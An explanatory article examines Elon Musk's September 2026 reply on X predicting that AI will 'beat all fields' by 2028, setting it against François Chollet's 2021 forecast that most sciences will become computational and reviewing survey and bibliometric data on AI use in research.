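# Elon Musk's September 2026 forecast that AI will beat humans in all fields by 2028

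## The exchange between Chollet and Musk in September 2026

In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and owns the social network X, predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. He made the prediction in a short reply on X to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had just reshared his May 2021 forecast that within 10 to 20 years nearly every science would become, in practice, a branch of computer science. Musk called Chollet's forecast conservative.

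Chollet's forecast was about the methods of science, while Musk's was about whether AI will do better than people, in science and outside it. Much of the press coverage treated Musk's forecast as Chollet's with a different date.

### Sequence, date and reach

At 17:05 UTC on Tuesday 22 September 2026, Chollet reshared a post from his 2021 thread on Twitter (now X) and added a two-sentence comment. He wrote that the original had met "enormous pushback" more than five years earlier, but that the prediction was "looking obvious by the day now". Chum (2026) embedded the comment and its link in *Mausk*, an article on the Polish telecoms site Telix. The time comes from the post's ID number in that link, because X encodes the time of posting in each ID.

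In a two-sentence reply, Musk told Chollet that his forecast had been too conservative. "AI will beat all fields by the end of next year or maybe 2028," Musk wrote, "at the latest". The English wording comes from Mehta (2026), *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, in the Free Press Journal of Mumbai.

The reports are dated 23 September, but Musk may well have posted the day before. The earliest report with a known publication time is Jin (2026), *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, which appeared on the Russian technology site iXBT at 09:41 Moscow time (06:41 UTC) and cited an earlier story in the Indian outlet Firstpost. Musk therefore replied within thirteen and a half hours of Chollet's post. That whole interval falls on 22 September on the American west coast, but it runs past midnight in Europe and India.

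Jin, Mehta and Chum don't report how many views the reply received, but a similar post offers a rough guide. On 31 August Musk had told Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel, that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of the next year. The AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced that post two days later in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), and his copy shows 1.54 million views, 553 replies, 901 reposts and about 9,100 likes. The September reply could plausibly have had an audience of the same order, though views vary a great deal from post to post. At least five outlets had covered the exchange, in English, Russian and Polish, by the early afternoon of 23 September, UTC, less than a day after Chollet's post.

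None of the three articles quotes anything further from either man in the thread, and none shows Chollet answering the charge of conservatism or Musk explaining himself. Jin and Chum also report a second forecast, of at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years. Chum presents it as something Musk went on to add, but another post embedded in Chum's article shows that it came from an interview with the Chinese broadcaster CCTV Finance.

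### The dates and the wording

In September 2026, "the end of next year" meant 31 December 2027, about fifteen months away. "2028, at the latest" is less precise, but Musk presumably meant some point during 2028, since the start of that year is only a day after the first deadline. If so, the final deadline for his forecast is 31 December 2028, a little over twenty-seven months after he made it.

Chollet's window of 10 to 20 years from May 2021 runs from May 2031 to May 2041. When he reshared the thread, those dates were four years and eight months away and fourteen years and eight months away. Even the later of Musk's dates is more than two years before the start of Chollet's window.

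Musk changed the predicted event as well as the date, although the dates and the word "conservative" suggest a disagreement only about speed. If AI did outperform everyone working in chemistry, chemistry would certainly depend on computing, so Chollet's forecast would also come true, at least for that science. But Chollet's forecast could come true without Musk's, because chemists could be unable to work without computers and still be better at chemistry than any machine.

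The end of Musk's sentence combines "maybe", which is a hedge, with "at the latest", which rules out any later date. The two are consistent if he thought 2027 likely, 2028 possible and anything later out of the question. On that reading, he was cautious about 2027 and very confident about 2028. He may also have typed a quick reply without weighing either phrase. Either way, the forecast fails only if it has not come true by the end of 2028, so it can't be marked wrong at the end of 2027.

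Musk gave no probability for the claim, and his "will" is a poor guide to how likely he thinks it is. He had earlier put the chance that Grok 5, a planned model from his own company, would achieve artificial general intelligence at "10 percent and rising". Soon afterwards, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk's AGI Claim to His Face*, he declared that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI".

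He gave no reasons in the September reply either, and did not define "beat" or "fields". The omission matters more because, three weeks earlier, he had told Rauch that he was expressly leaving out work that requires "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* took that limit to exclude everything from manufacturing to manual labour. The reply to Chollet has no such exception. Musk may have dropped the limit or taken it for granted, which makes a large difference for a field such as archaeology, where part of the work is digging.

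### François Chollet

Programmers know Chollet mainly as the creator of Keras, a software library for assembling neural networks, the layered statistical models behind modern AI, from ready-made parts. According to his website, he started the project in 2015 and still leads it. He also contributed to TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning platform, until 2021, and wrote the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He co-founded the AI company Ndea and ARC Prize, which runs competitions built on puzzles that test whether a program can work out a rule it has not met before. He lists abstraction first among his research interests and describes algorithms capable of it on their own as general intelligence.

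Chollet was skeptical of short timelines in his earlier writing. In his 2012 essay *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, he argued that science had advanced linearly despite exponentially growing resources. In July 2017 he wrote that AI was "still very far from human-level", because models at the time could handle only situations close to their training data. That November he argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself in a runaway loop, rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

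Those essays are older than the 2021 thread and much older than the models of 2026, so they cannot show what Chollet thought when he reshared the thread. They are still some evidence against reading his comment as a move towards Musk's position. He was saying that a forecast about computation in science had proved correct, and neither of his two sentences mentions AI outperforming scientists.

### Elon Musk's position in AI

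In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with Sam Altman, now its chief executive. He left in 2018, reportedly after disagreements over Altman's direction, and according to Landymore he has since filed several lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Malumatfuruş's *Elon Musk'ın Yapay Zekânın Geleceği Hakkındaki Görüşleri* (2026), a Turkish fact-check of statements attributed to him, Musk complains that OpenAI began as an open-source non-profit and became a closed, profit-seeking business close to Microsoft. He later founded xAI, whose model Grok he promotes as an uncensored seeker of truth, in contrast to rivals he considers politically correct.

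SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. It went public in June at a value of more than $2 trillion, and it bought Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool. In July the merged company renamed itself SpaceXAI and released Grok 4.5. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) put Musk's fortune at nearly $952 billion that month.

So Musk had a large financial interest in what investors expected of AI when he wrote to Chollet. That is a reason to want evidence for the forecast beyond his word, though it does not show that he disbelieved it. His reply named no company or model, so it was not an advertisement for Grok. In July he had conceded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "obviously currently the leader in AI", and that he had been wrong to write it off in September 2025. When Grok 4.5 came out, the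 testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind three Anthropic models.

Musk also controls X, where the exchange took place. He bought it in 2022, when it was still called Twitter, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and xAI later acquired it. Researchers were already using the network to argue about papers and new models, and they stayed. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, releases, hiring moves and technical disputes now often appear there before other media report them; a resignation thread by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 100 million views. X is no longer the largest platform of its kind, with 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026 against 141.5 million for Threads, but a remark about AI posted there is likely to reach both the people who build the systems and the journalists who cover them. X also favours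 short posts, which may partly explain why Musk's forecast about every area of expert work was a single sentence.

### AI at the time of the exchange

Forecasts of this kind are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", while Musk has defined it both as AI that is "smarter than the smartest human" and as AI that can do whatever a person with a computer can do. Superintelligence usually means something beyond AGI, but neither term has an agreed threshold, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) points out.

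Musk used neither word in his reply to Chollet. "All fields" could mean something less than AGI, if he meant only the sciences in Chollet's thread, or something more, if he meant physical work as well as thinking.

By September 2026, researchers in several sciences already used AI routinely. Mehta mentions protein folding, materials science and climate modelling. The strongest general-purpose models had also become a matter of national security. Over the summer, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after reports that suspected Chinese hackers had gained access to Mythos.

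The most striking results soon came from mathematics. Roughly two weeks after the exchange, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in the field, along with many others, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #189*, called it the biggest day so far in the history of mathematics. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

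AI systems' abilities were still uneven. In early September, Marcus objected that they still made things up and that none could write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, told an NDTV conference in October that some models were superhuman in specific fields but still struggled with tasks that people find fairly easy. Turner nevertheless thought superintelligence might be only a year to 18 months away.

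Musk went further on 22 November, two months after Chollet reshared his thread, when he wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed readers to the "Singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. He was responding to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, and El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not identify a model or offer specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

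## Chollet's 2021 forecast that science would become a branch of computer science

Chollet made his forecast in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-known AI system in science at the time was AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Chollet was writing about computing in general, including AI, and his claim was milder than its wording suggests.

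### The thread

Chollet applied his 10-to-20-year forecast to physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and even archaeology. He expected the change to come from realistic simulation, the analysis of very large datasets, and machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

Archaeology illustrates the idea better than physics, because physicists have relied on computers since the 1940s. An archaeologist can simulate how a settlement grew, compare thousands of dated finds from different sites, or train a program to spot the outlines of buried walls in aerial photographs. People would still have to dig, but the choice of where to dig and much of the later interpretation would depend on computing.

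Chollet also compared science with business. The idea that most companies would become technology companies would have sounded far-fetched in 2000, yet two decades later he could describe Walmart, the French insurer AXA and the courier FedEx as "tech companies". Mehta points out that Walmart and FedEx now rely heavily on software but still run their old retail and logistics businesses. By the same logic, a chemistry department of the 2030s would still make and test compounds, but its members would need to model, program and handle data to keep up with rival departments.

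Chollet told readers to take the forecast "seriously, but not literally". Read that way, and with the companies in mind, his claim is that working scientists will need to be skilled in computing. Being an indispensable tool is the weakest sense in which AI could be said to "beat" a field.

The instruction makes the forecast hard to test. Chollet set no threshold for "nearly every", and he did not say whether a scientist who relies on other people's software has the necessary skill. A biologist who uses a website to predict a protein's structure from its sequence depends on computing but may know very little about it.

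### The joke about linguists

This mild reading fits badly with Chollet's joke in the thread about linguists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that covers translation, speech recognition and other work with human language. The joke hints that computer scientists may end up displacing the specialists.

There is some precedent for this. Early language programs depended on grammar rules that experts wrote by hand. From the 1980s, researchers got better results with statistics on large collections of text, and later with neural networks, using hardly any explicit grammar. According to a much-repeated story, Frederick Jelinek, who led speech-recognition research at IBM, said that his system improved every time he fired a linguist.

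If chemistry went the same way, a chemist's training would lose much of its value, and Chollet's forecast would be much closer to Musk's. The business comparison has a similar implication, since Amazon, one of Walmart's most dangerous competitors, started on the internet and learned retail afterwards.

But the linguists lost their place in an engineering task. People who use a translation program want good translations and don't care whether its designers can explain relative clauses. Linguists still work on the separate question of why languages have the grammar they do. Explanation is also a goal of most of the sciences on Chollet's list. Medicine is a mixed case, because a patient may be content with a treatment that works for reasons nobody understands.

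A joke is weak evidence of what Chollet believed, and the rest of the thread supports the mild reading. In a May 2024 remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted on his blog, Chollet wrote that a shortage of wordy, low-value papers was not holding research back, and that using language models to produce a hundred times more of them would slow science down. This also supports the mild reading, because he was treating the models as a tool that researchers could use badly.

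### The pushback

Chollet's recollection of "enormous pushback" is the main evidence for how people received the thread in 2021. Mehta repeats it without naming a critic or describing an objection. Scientists were already arguing about whether work done by computer really counts as chemistry, biology or another science, so the most likely objection is that it doesn't.

*Responding to 'That's not biology/chemistry!'* (2019) gives an example from two years before the thread. A Spanish chemist had written to Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to ask for advice. The chemist's group used imaging at several wavelengths and a neural network to tell dog bites from wolf bites. Some analytical chemists had told the group that this was "not chemistry at all" and that it shamed the profession.

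Chollet's comparison with companies answers that complaint reasonably well. A chemist who trains a neural network to answer a chemical question is still doing chemistry, just as Walmart is still a shop. But this also weakens his headline claim, because if the question determines the field, chemistry stays chemistry however much computing it uses, and "branch of computer science" is a figure of speech. Chollet more or less concedes this when he advises against taking the forecast literally.

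Chollet's forecast was also arguably late, because scientists had been debating for years whether computing had changed the nature of their work.

### The third pillar and the fourth paradigm

Philosophers and scientists traditionally describe two routes to scientific knowledge, observation (including experiment) and theory. In 2005 a committee advising the US president on information technology called computational science the "third pillar" alongside them. Its examples were hard to test in a laboratory or work out with pen and paper, such as climate shifts over several centuries, the stresses on an aircraft in flight and the explosion of a star. *Computational Science*, an article from TAMEST, a Texas academy of science and engineering, adds a medical example, in which researchers simulated the movements of an HIV protein to help design drugs against it.

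Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, went a step further in a talk on 11 January 2007. *The Fourth Paradigm* (Hey, Tansley and Tolle, 2009) includes an edited transcript. In Gray's account, science began as the description of nature, added theory over the last few hundred years, and turned to simulation in the last few decades because many theoretical models had become too complicated to solve by hand. The fourth paradigm was data exploration. Gray said that instruments and simulations now sent their output straight to computers, where software processed it, and that scientists saw it only late in the process.

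Gray had spent about ten years among astronomers, and he illustrated the point with their budgets. A telescope might have $15 million to $20 million of equipment and 20 to 50 people to operate it, while thousands of people wrote the code to handle its data. At the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a project to map the sky, software cost more than the equipment.

Gray also predicted that every discipline would grow two computational branches. Ecology, for example, already had computational ecology, which simulates ecosystems, and eco-informatics, which collects and analyses information about them. His talk therefore included two of Chollet's three drivers, simulation and large-scale data analysis, fourteen years before Chollet's thread. Chollet added machine learning and a date, and described each science as becoming a branch of computing rather than gaining computational branches of its own.

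Moshe Vardi thought that even Gray's version went too far. In an editorial for Communications of the ACM, the computing journal he then edited, Vardi argued that science still had only two legs, theory and experiment, and that computation had always been part of both. Scientists need it to apply Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism to a real object and to analyse measurements. In his view, only the scale had changed. One experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produced 40 terabytes of raw data a second, far too much to store, so custom hardware had to filter it as it arrived.

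Tony Hey, one of the editors of Gray's talk, replied that simulation and data analysis were new methodologies that scientists now needed. Vardi answered that theory had been mathematical long before it was computational, and that experiments had always needed statistics, yet nobody called mathematics or statistics a leg of science. Both accepted that science had become thoroughly computational.

That argument also works against the literal form of Chollet's forecast, since physicists need mathematics but physics is not a branch of it. The argument makes the mild form look less daring, at least for physics or climate science, where Vardi thought the change had already happened. The forecast was riskier for fields such as archaeology and parts of biology and medicine, and for machine learning, which neither the 2005 committee nor Gray had treated as central.

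### How many scientists use AI

Most of the evidence since 2021 concerns AI, which is only part of what Chollet meant. His forecast also covers chemists who simulate reactions with conventional software and biologists who write ordinary code to sort genetic data, but counts of AI use don't include them.

Surveys of researchers give the highest figures. The publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers in 2025 and found that 84% used AI tools, according to Knowledgespeak's *AI adoption among researchers has reached 84% as expectations undergo major adjustment*. In the same survey, 62% used AI for research or publication tasks, up from 45% a year earlier, according to Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*. Elsevier, another publisher, surveyed 3,200 researchers and found that 58% used AI tools, up from a little over a third the year before.

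Much of this use has little to do with computational science. In Elsevier's survey, as described in Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, 61% used AI to find recent research, 51% to collect and summarise literature and 41% to prepare grant applications, and researchers preferred to do the creative work themselves. Springer Nature's March 2026 survey, published as *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), received 10,480 responses from 117 countries or economies. Nearly half of the respondents often used AI to gather information and edit text. The share was about 48% among people with less than three years' experience and 34% among those with twenty years or more, so it will probably rise as the older group retires. People interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would raise all these numbers.

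Several research teams have instead looked for AI in published papers, using different definitions. *Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) searched abstracts for terms such as "machine learning", so it counted papers by philosophers who criticise AI as well as papers by biologists who use it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) tried to count only papers that used AI. It used a language model to pick out the sentences in each abstract that described the research method, and then to classify each method as AI or something else. On 911 abstracts that people had also checked, about 86% of the model's "AI" labels were correct, and the model found about 98% of the papers that used AI.

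*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counted only foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and others can adapt to many tasks. It used the sentences around each citation of a model to determine whether the scientists had run the model, adapted it or only mentioned it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used a language model trained to recognise AI-assisted research in six natural sciences from titles and abstracts. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.

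| Study | What counts | Coverage | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duede and colleagues | AI term in the abstract | about 77 million papers, 20 fields, 1985–2022 | nearly 9% in 2022 |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI among the methods in the abstract | 227 million works, 46 fields, 1960–2024 | 2.8% to 10.7% in 2024, depending on the domain, among works that report a method |
| Trišović and colleagues | use or adaptation of a foundation model | 522,248 papers citing 1,629 models | 1.5% of all publications in 2024 |
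| Hao and colleagues | AI-assisted research, judged by title and abstract | 41.3 million papers, six natural sciences, 1980–2025 | 0.75% over the whole period |

The figure from Hao and colleagues is so low partly because it averages over 45 years, and hardly anyone used AI for most of that time. Estimates also depend on what counts as AI, and even single techniques are classified differently. Hao and colleagues list principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few, among the most common AI methods in science, but one of the word lists that Castro-Torres and colleagues used classifies it as conventional statistics.

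Searching only abstracts also misses much of the use of AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 7.6% of about 348,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE when they examined the full text, but in only 2.1% when they examined the abstracts. They suspect that 7.6% is too high for science as a whole, because the journal favours quantitative work. Trišović and colleagues calculate that counting every paper that cites a foundation model, by contrast, would overstate real use by 160%, because most of these papers only mention the model.

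The surveys and the paper counts conflict less than they seem to, because a majority of researchers can use AI while only a small minority of papers depend on it. A methods section describes what other scientists need to interpret and repeat the work, so a chatbot that helped find the literature or polish the English doesn't belong there.

Castro-Torres and colleagues put the AI share in 2024 at 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences, and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Neuroscience reached 10%, while ecology, education, and the arts and humanities were below 1%. These low shares give little support to Chollet's forecast for archaeologists. But computer science was only at 23.5%, so a science could become entirely computational and still have a modest AI share.

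Growth, however, is fast almost everywhere. Between 2005 and 2024, the share of AI-based work rose at least fourfold in every field except control engineering, which had started early and already had the second-highest share. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the number of papers in the Nature group of journals that refer to AI rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year.

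The share of publications using foundation models rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, doubling about every 21 months. Trišović and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy. At the same growth rate, foundation models would reach that level across science around 2032, a year or so into Chollet's window. This is a rough extrapolation, and growth usually slows as a tool becomes common. But the data end in 2024, before the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026, so the share may already be well above the trend.

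### Whether scientists depend on it

Chollet predicted that scientists could not do competitive work without computing, which is a stronger claim than that its use would be widespread. AlphaFold is probably the best evidence for his forecast. Working out the structure of one protein by experiment routinely takes months. In 2020 AlphaFold scored 87 in the hardest category of a blind competition, where earlier winners had typically scored between 30 and 50. The score is roughly the percentage of a protein's building blocks placed correctly. DeepMind later released predicted structures for about 215 million proteins. A structural biologist who ignored them would give up a large head start.

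AI also depends on experimental science. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, notes that AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined since the 1970s. Biologists told Nielsen that nobody would accept one of its predictions on its own, though it could save months of work. However, one comparison of 904 human proteins found AlphaFold usually more accurate than structures obtained by NMR spectroscopy, an established experimental method. Experimental structures also already rely heavily on theory and calculation, as Vardi would have expected.

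Career data give a broader test of whether AI is becoming indispensable, because they can show whether scientists without it fall behind. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times more papers, receive 4.84 times more citations and become project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who don't. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may still adopt new tools sooner, and the team accepts that it can't fully establish cause and effect. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would be useful but not indispensable, since most of the scientists in the data were still publishing without it.

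AI also spreads more easily in some areas of research than in others. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how far a batch of papers extended from its centre. That distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for the rest. Papers that built on the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same conventional study. They think the most likely reason for this narrowing is that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where evidence is inherently scarce, may be neglected.

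A lack of clean data would be a serious obstacle to Chollet's forecast for "nearly every" science. Nielsen once shared this worry but had changed his mind by 2023, because models trained on broad material often do well on tasks for which they have seen few examples. The general-purpose models of 2026 fit that pattern better than AlphaFold does. They also complicate Chollet's forecast because they can write the code for an analysis, so scientists may soon be unable to work without computing but need less skill in it than they did in 2021.

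### Whether computer science is absorbing other fields

A science would become a branch of computer science in anything like a literal sense only if its questions and standards came from computer science, or if computer scientists took over the work. Duede and colleagues have the most direct evidence on the first possibility. They used a language model to convert tens of millions of papers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content, and averaged the vectors for each field and year. This let them measure how closely a field's AI papers resembled AI papers in computer science and other papers in their own field. A score of 1 means two averages point in exactly the same direction.

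Between 1985 and 2023, AI papers in most sciences became more similar to computer science research. The similarity rose by 43% in chemistry, 37% in medicine, 29% in physics and 28% in biology. In 16 of the 20 fields studied, AI papers also became less similar to other research in their own field. Duede and colleagues compare this to oil and water because AI work is spreading through the journals of every discipline without mixing with the other research there.

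Despite the trends, AI papers were still, on average, much more similar to other papers in their own field than to AI papers in computer science. Across all fields and years, the average similarity was 0.94 within the field and 0.71 with computer science. Averaging over thousands of papers hides a lot of variety, but these numbers would be unlikely if computer science had absorbed the other fields.

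Castro-Torres and colleagues similarly see signs that AI has not yet changed how most fields produce knowledge. AI-based papers cite computer science more than other papers do, but they concentrate on a few topics and rely on familiar statistical methods.

There is also little sign of computer scientists moving into other sciences. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) found that scholars who develop AI rarely collaborate with those who apply it, so chemists and biologists seem mostly to be adopting the tools themselves. In the data of Hao and colleagues, teams on AI papers were smaller mainly because they had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 against 2.89 on other papers. The average number of established scientists differed less, at 3.58 against 4.01.

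The 2024 Nobel Prizes brought the question to a wider public. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, and a day later Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold. Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* described this as an apparent takeover by computer science. The physicist Giorgio Parisi, also a Nobel laureate, saw physics as expanding into new areas, which is nearly the opposite of Chollet's forecast. David Jones, a bioinformatician, credited the chemistry award partly to knowledge that structural and computational biologists had built up over many years.

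Trišović and colleagues found that 38% of 2024 papers in linguistics, the subject of Chollet's joke, used or adapted a foundation model. That was twice the share in computer science and far more than in any other field. Linguistics is also one of the four fields in which Duede and colleagues saw AI papers and other papers grow more alike. Linguists may have adopted the new models faster than anyone else, which would make their field the best example of the mild forecast. But both teams took their fields from Semantic Scholar, a database that can file one paper under several disciplines, so a computer scientist's paper on translation may also count as linguistics. If many of the 38% are papers of that kind, the figure fits the joke at least as well as the forecast.

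## What "AI will beat all fields" can mean

Musk did not define "beat" or "all fields" in the September reply. Beating a field could mean anything from becoming a tool that specialists can't do without to leaving them no work, and the fields could be a handful of sciences or every kind of skilled labour. The forecast is already close to true in its mildest sense, but in its strongest sense it would require, for example, robots that dig better than archaeologists by the end of 2028.

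### Four readings of "beat"

The weakest reading is that AI becomes an indispensable tool. Specialists still do the work, but they can no longer do it competitively without computing or AI. A stronger reading is that AI does a field's tasks better than the average qualified practitioner. A still stronger one is that it does them better than any living practitioner. The strongest reading is full replacement, in which AI and machines do all of the field's work better than people, and the field needs no people.

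Archaeology is a good field for comparing these readings, because it combines desk work, laboratory work and manual labour.

| Task | Indispensable tool | Better than the typical specialist | Better than the best specialist | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading texts | Scholars use software to suggest missing letters in a damaged inscription | AI makes fewer errors than an average expert on inscriptions | AI reads texts that defeat every living expert | Machines also find, clean and photograph the texts |
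| Dating finds | Software turns laboratory measurements into calendar dates | AI's dates are more accurate than an average specialist's | No specialist can improve on AI's dates | Machines also take and prepare the samples |
| Planning a dig | The team chooses its trenches with aerial images and simulations | AI's plan finds more for the same money than an average director's | AI's plan finds more than any director's | AI also obtains the permits and runs the project |
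| Digging | Excavators record each layer digitally | A robot digs more carefully than an average excavator | A robot digs more carefully than the most skilled excavator | Robots dig the whole site with nobody there |
| Interpreting a site | Archaeologists test their explanations on computer models | AI's account survives later finds better than an average archaeologist's | AI's account survives better than anyone's | AI also decides which questions to pursue |

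Archaeology already fits parts of the "indispensable tool" column. A radiocarbon laboratory measures the carbon-14 left in a sample, and software uses a calibration curve, built largely from tree rings, to convert the result into a range of calendar dates. An archaeologist without a computer would struggle to publish a dated sequence.

An AI that was better than the typical specialist would still be worse than roughly half the profession. Museums and universities might use it for routine inscriptions and send the difficult ones to people. Once AI was better than the best specialist, difficulty would no longer be a reason to consult a person. That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because no archaeologist is the best at all five tasks. AI would have to beat one person at Greek inscriptions, another at radiocarbon dating and a third at excavation.

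Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* similarly distinguishes two kinds of AI. The first does experts' work reliably but still makes the occasional dumb mistake. The second, more advanced kind does everything even the most capable people do with their minds, without help or oversight.

AI could be better than every specialist in a field without replacing them. For some years after a computer first beat the world chess champion, a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone. If archaeologists could similarly improve an AI's interpretation of a site, the field would still need them, even if no archaeologist working alone could match the AI.

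Interpretation is also the hardest of the five tasks to judge. Excavation destroys the layers it uncovers, so nobody can dig the same trench again to see who was right. Archaeologists may learn which account of a site is better only when someone excavates a similar site nearby, perhaps decades later.

### Which reading fits Musk's wording

Chollet asked that his forecast be taken "seriously, but not literally". Taken that way, it means that computing will become an indispensable tool in nearly every science. Musk is unlikely to have meant the same, because Mehta notes that this transition is already under way, so a deadline at the end of 2027 would add little.

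"Beat" implies an opponent, so the natural reading of Musk's phrase is that AI will beat the people who work in each field. Jin translated it this way, with a Russian headline in which AI surpasses people in all fields. "Beat" does not specify whether those people are average practitioners or the best ones, but Musk had been more specific three weeks earlier.

At a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina on 1 September, Musk predicted that AI would be "Stockfish-level good" at writing software at some point in 2027, and that it would then be "impossible for a human to compete" (IANS, 2026). Stockfish is a free chess program that beats every human player, even on an ordinary phone. To meet that standard, AI would have to be much better than the best specialist.

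He made a weaker claim about other work. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Add Up To $30 Trillion A Year*, he thought AI would be "extremely good" at every kind of engineering and digital work in a year to a year and a half. A system could be extremely good at structural engineering and still lose to the best structural engineers. But the day before, Musk had promised a "superhuman level" for everything digital in his reply to Guillermo Rauch, and NDTV quotes him as saying AI would be "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way, including in innovation" within a year or two.

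Other remarks by Musk come closer to predicting full replacement. Bersin's *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years* quotes him telling The Economist in July 2026 that AI would do everything better than people, "apart from being human, perhaps". But he expected that in around five years, so around 2031 rather than 2028. Unless he changed his mind within two months, he probably meant something less in September. "Beat" most likely means that AI will outperform the best specialists, though it could mean full replacement.

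### Whether Chollet's forecast was "conservative"

On that reading, Musk is comparing the dates of two different events when he says "conservative", so the gap between the dates is weak evidence of how far the two men disagree on the speed of progress. Chollet could believe that every science will depend on computing by 2028 and still doubt that AI will beat humans in any of them by then.

There is still a good case for Musk's comparison. A forecast can be conservative about the size of a change as well as its date, and Musk may have meant that Chollet had predicted too small a change. Musk's claim also implies a stronger version of Chollet's. Once AI did chemistry better than every chemist, for example, anyone who worked without it would fall behind at once.

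The argument depends on scientists using the AI, and people usually take time to adopt a new technology after it becomes capable. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Tells G20 Leaders AI Could Add $30 Trillion Yearly* cites economists who say that electricity, the combustion engine and the personal computer brought their largest gains only after businesses had reorganised around them. Laboratories would have more than two years to adjust before the earliest of Chollet's dates and more than twelve before the latest. That is probably enough time for them to adopt software that anyone can rent online.

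However, Musk's outcome would disprove one part of Chollet's forecast, that scientists will need computing skills. Code-writing models have already weakened that part. Science would have become computational, but AI would do the computing, so a chemist would not need those skills.

### What "all fields" covers

The narrowest reading of "all fields" is the sciences, since Musk was answering a post about them. Even the sciences include a good deal of physical work, such as synthesising compounds, performing surgery and digging at archaeological sites.

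The forecast could also mean that AI will beat humans at all intellectual work, including law, accounting and engineering. The best evidence for this reading is Musk's 31 August reply to Rauch, which Marcus reproduces and which covers "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)" by the end of 2027. At the G20 meeting, Musk made nearly the same exception, for shaping atoms "by hand", and added "probably" to the date.

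Musk named no particular field in the post to Rauch, but Free Press Journal, relying on a summary circulating on X, reported that he had named coding, research, writing, analysis, design, legal work, accounting, customer support and scientific modelling. The list is a reasonable guess at what "anything digital" includes. IBTimes Australia gives a similar list, also including research, for the "digital AI" he described at the G20. If research counts as digital, the forecast covers most of what a physicist or historian does but leaves out much of an experimental chemist's work.

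The widest scope also includes physical work. Musk's literal wording supports it, since he wrote "all" without exception, but his other statements count against it. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the G20 talk, says that bringing AI into the physical world takes longer than releasing software because it needs complex global supply chains. In the CCTV Finance interview, Musk forecast a billion humanoid robots within ten years, then perhaps 10 billion within 15 and 100 billion within 20, according to the Chinese business site 每经网's *马斯克预测未来世界* (2026). Those dates are all well after 2028.

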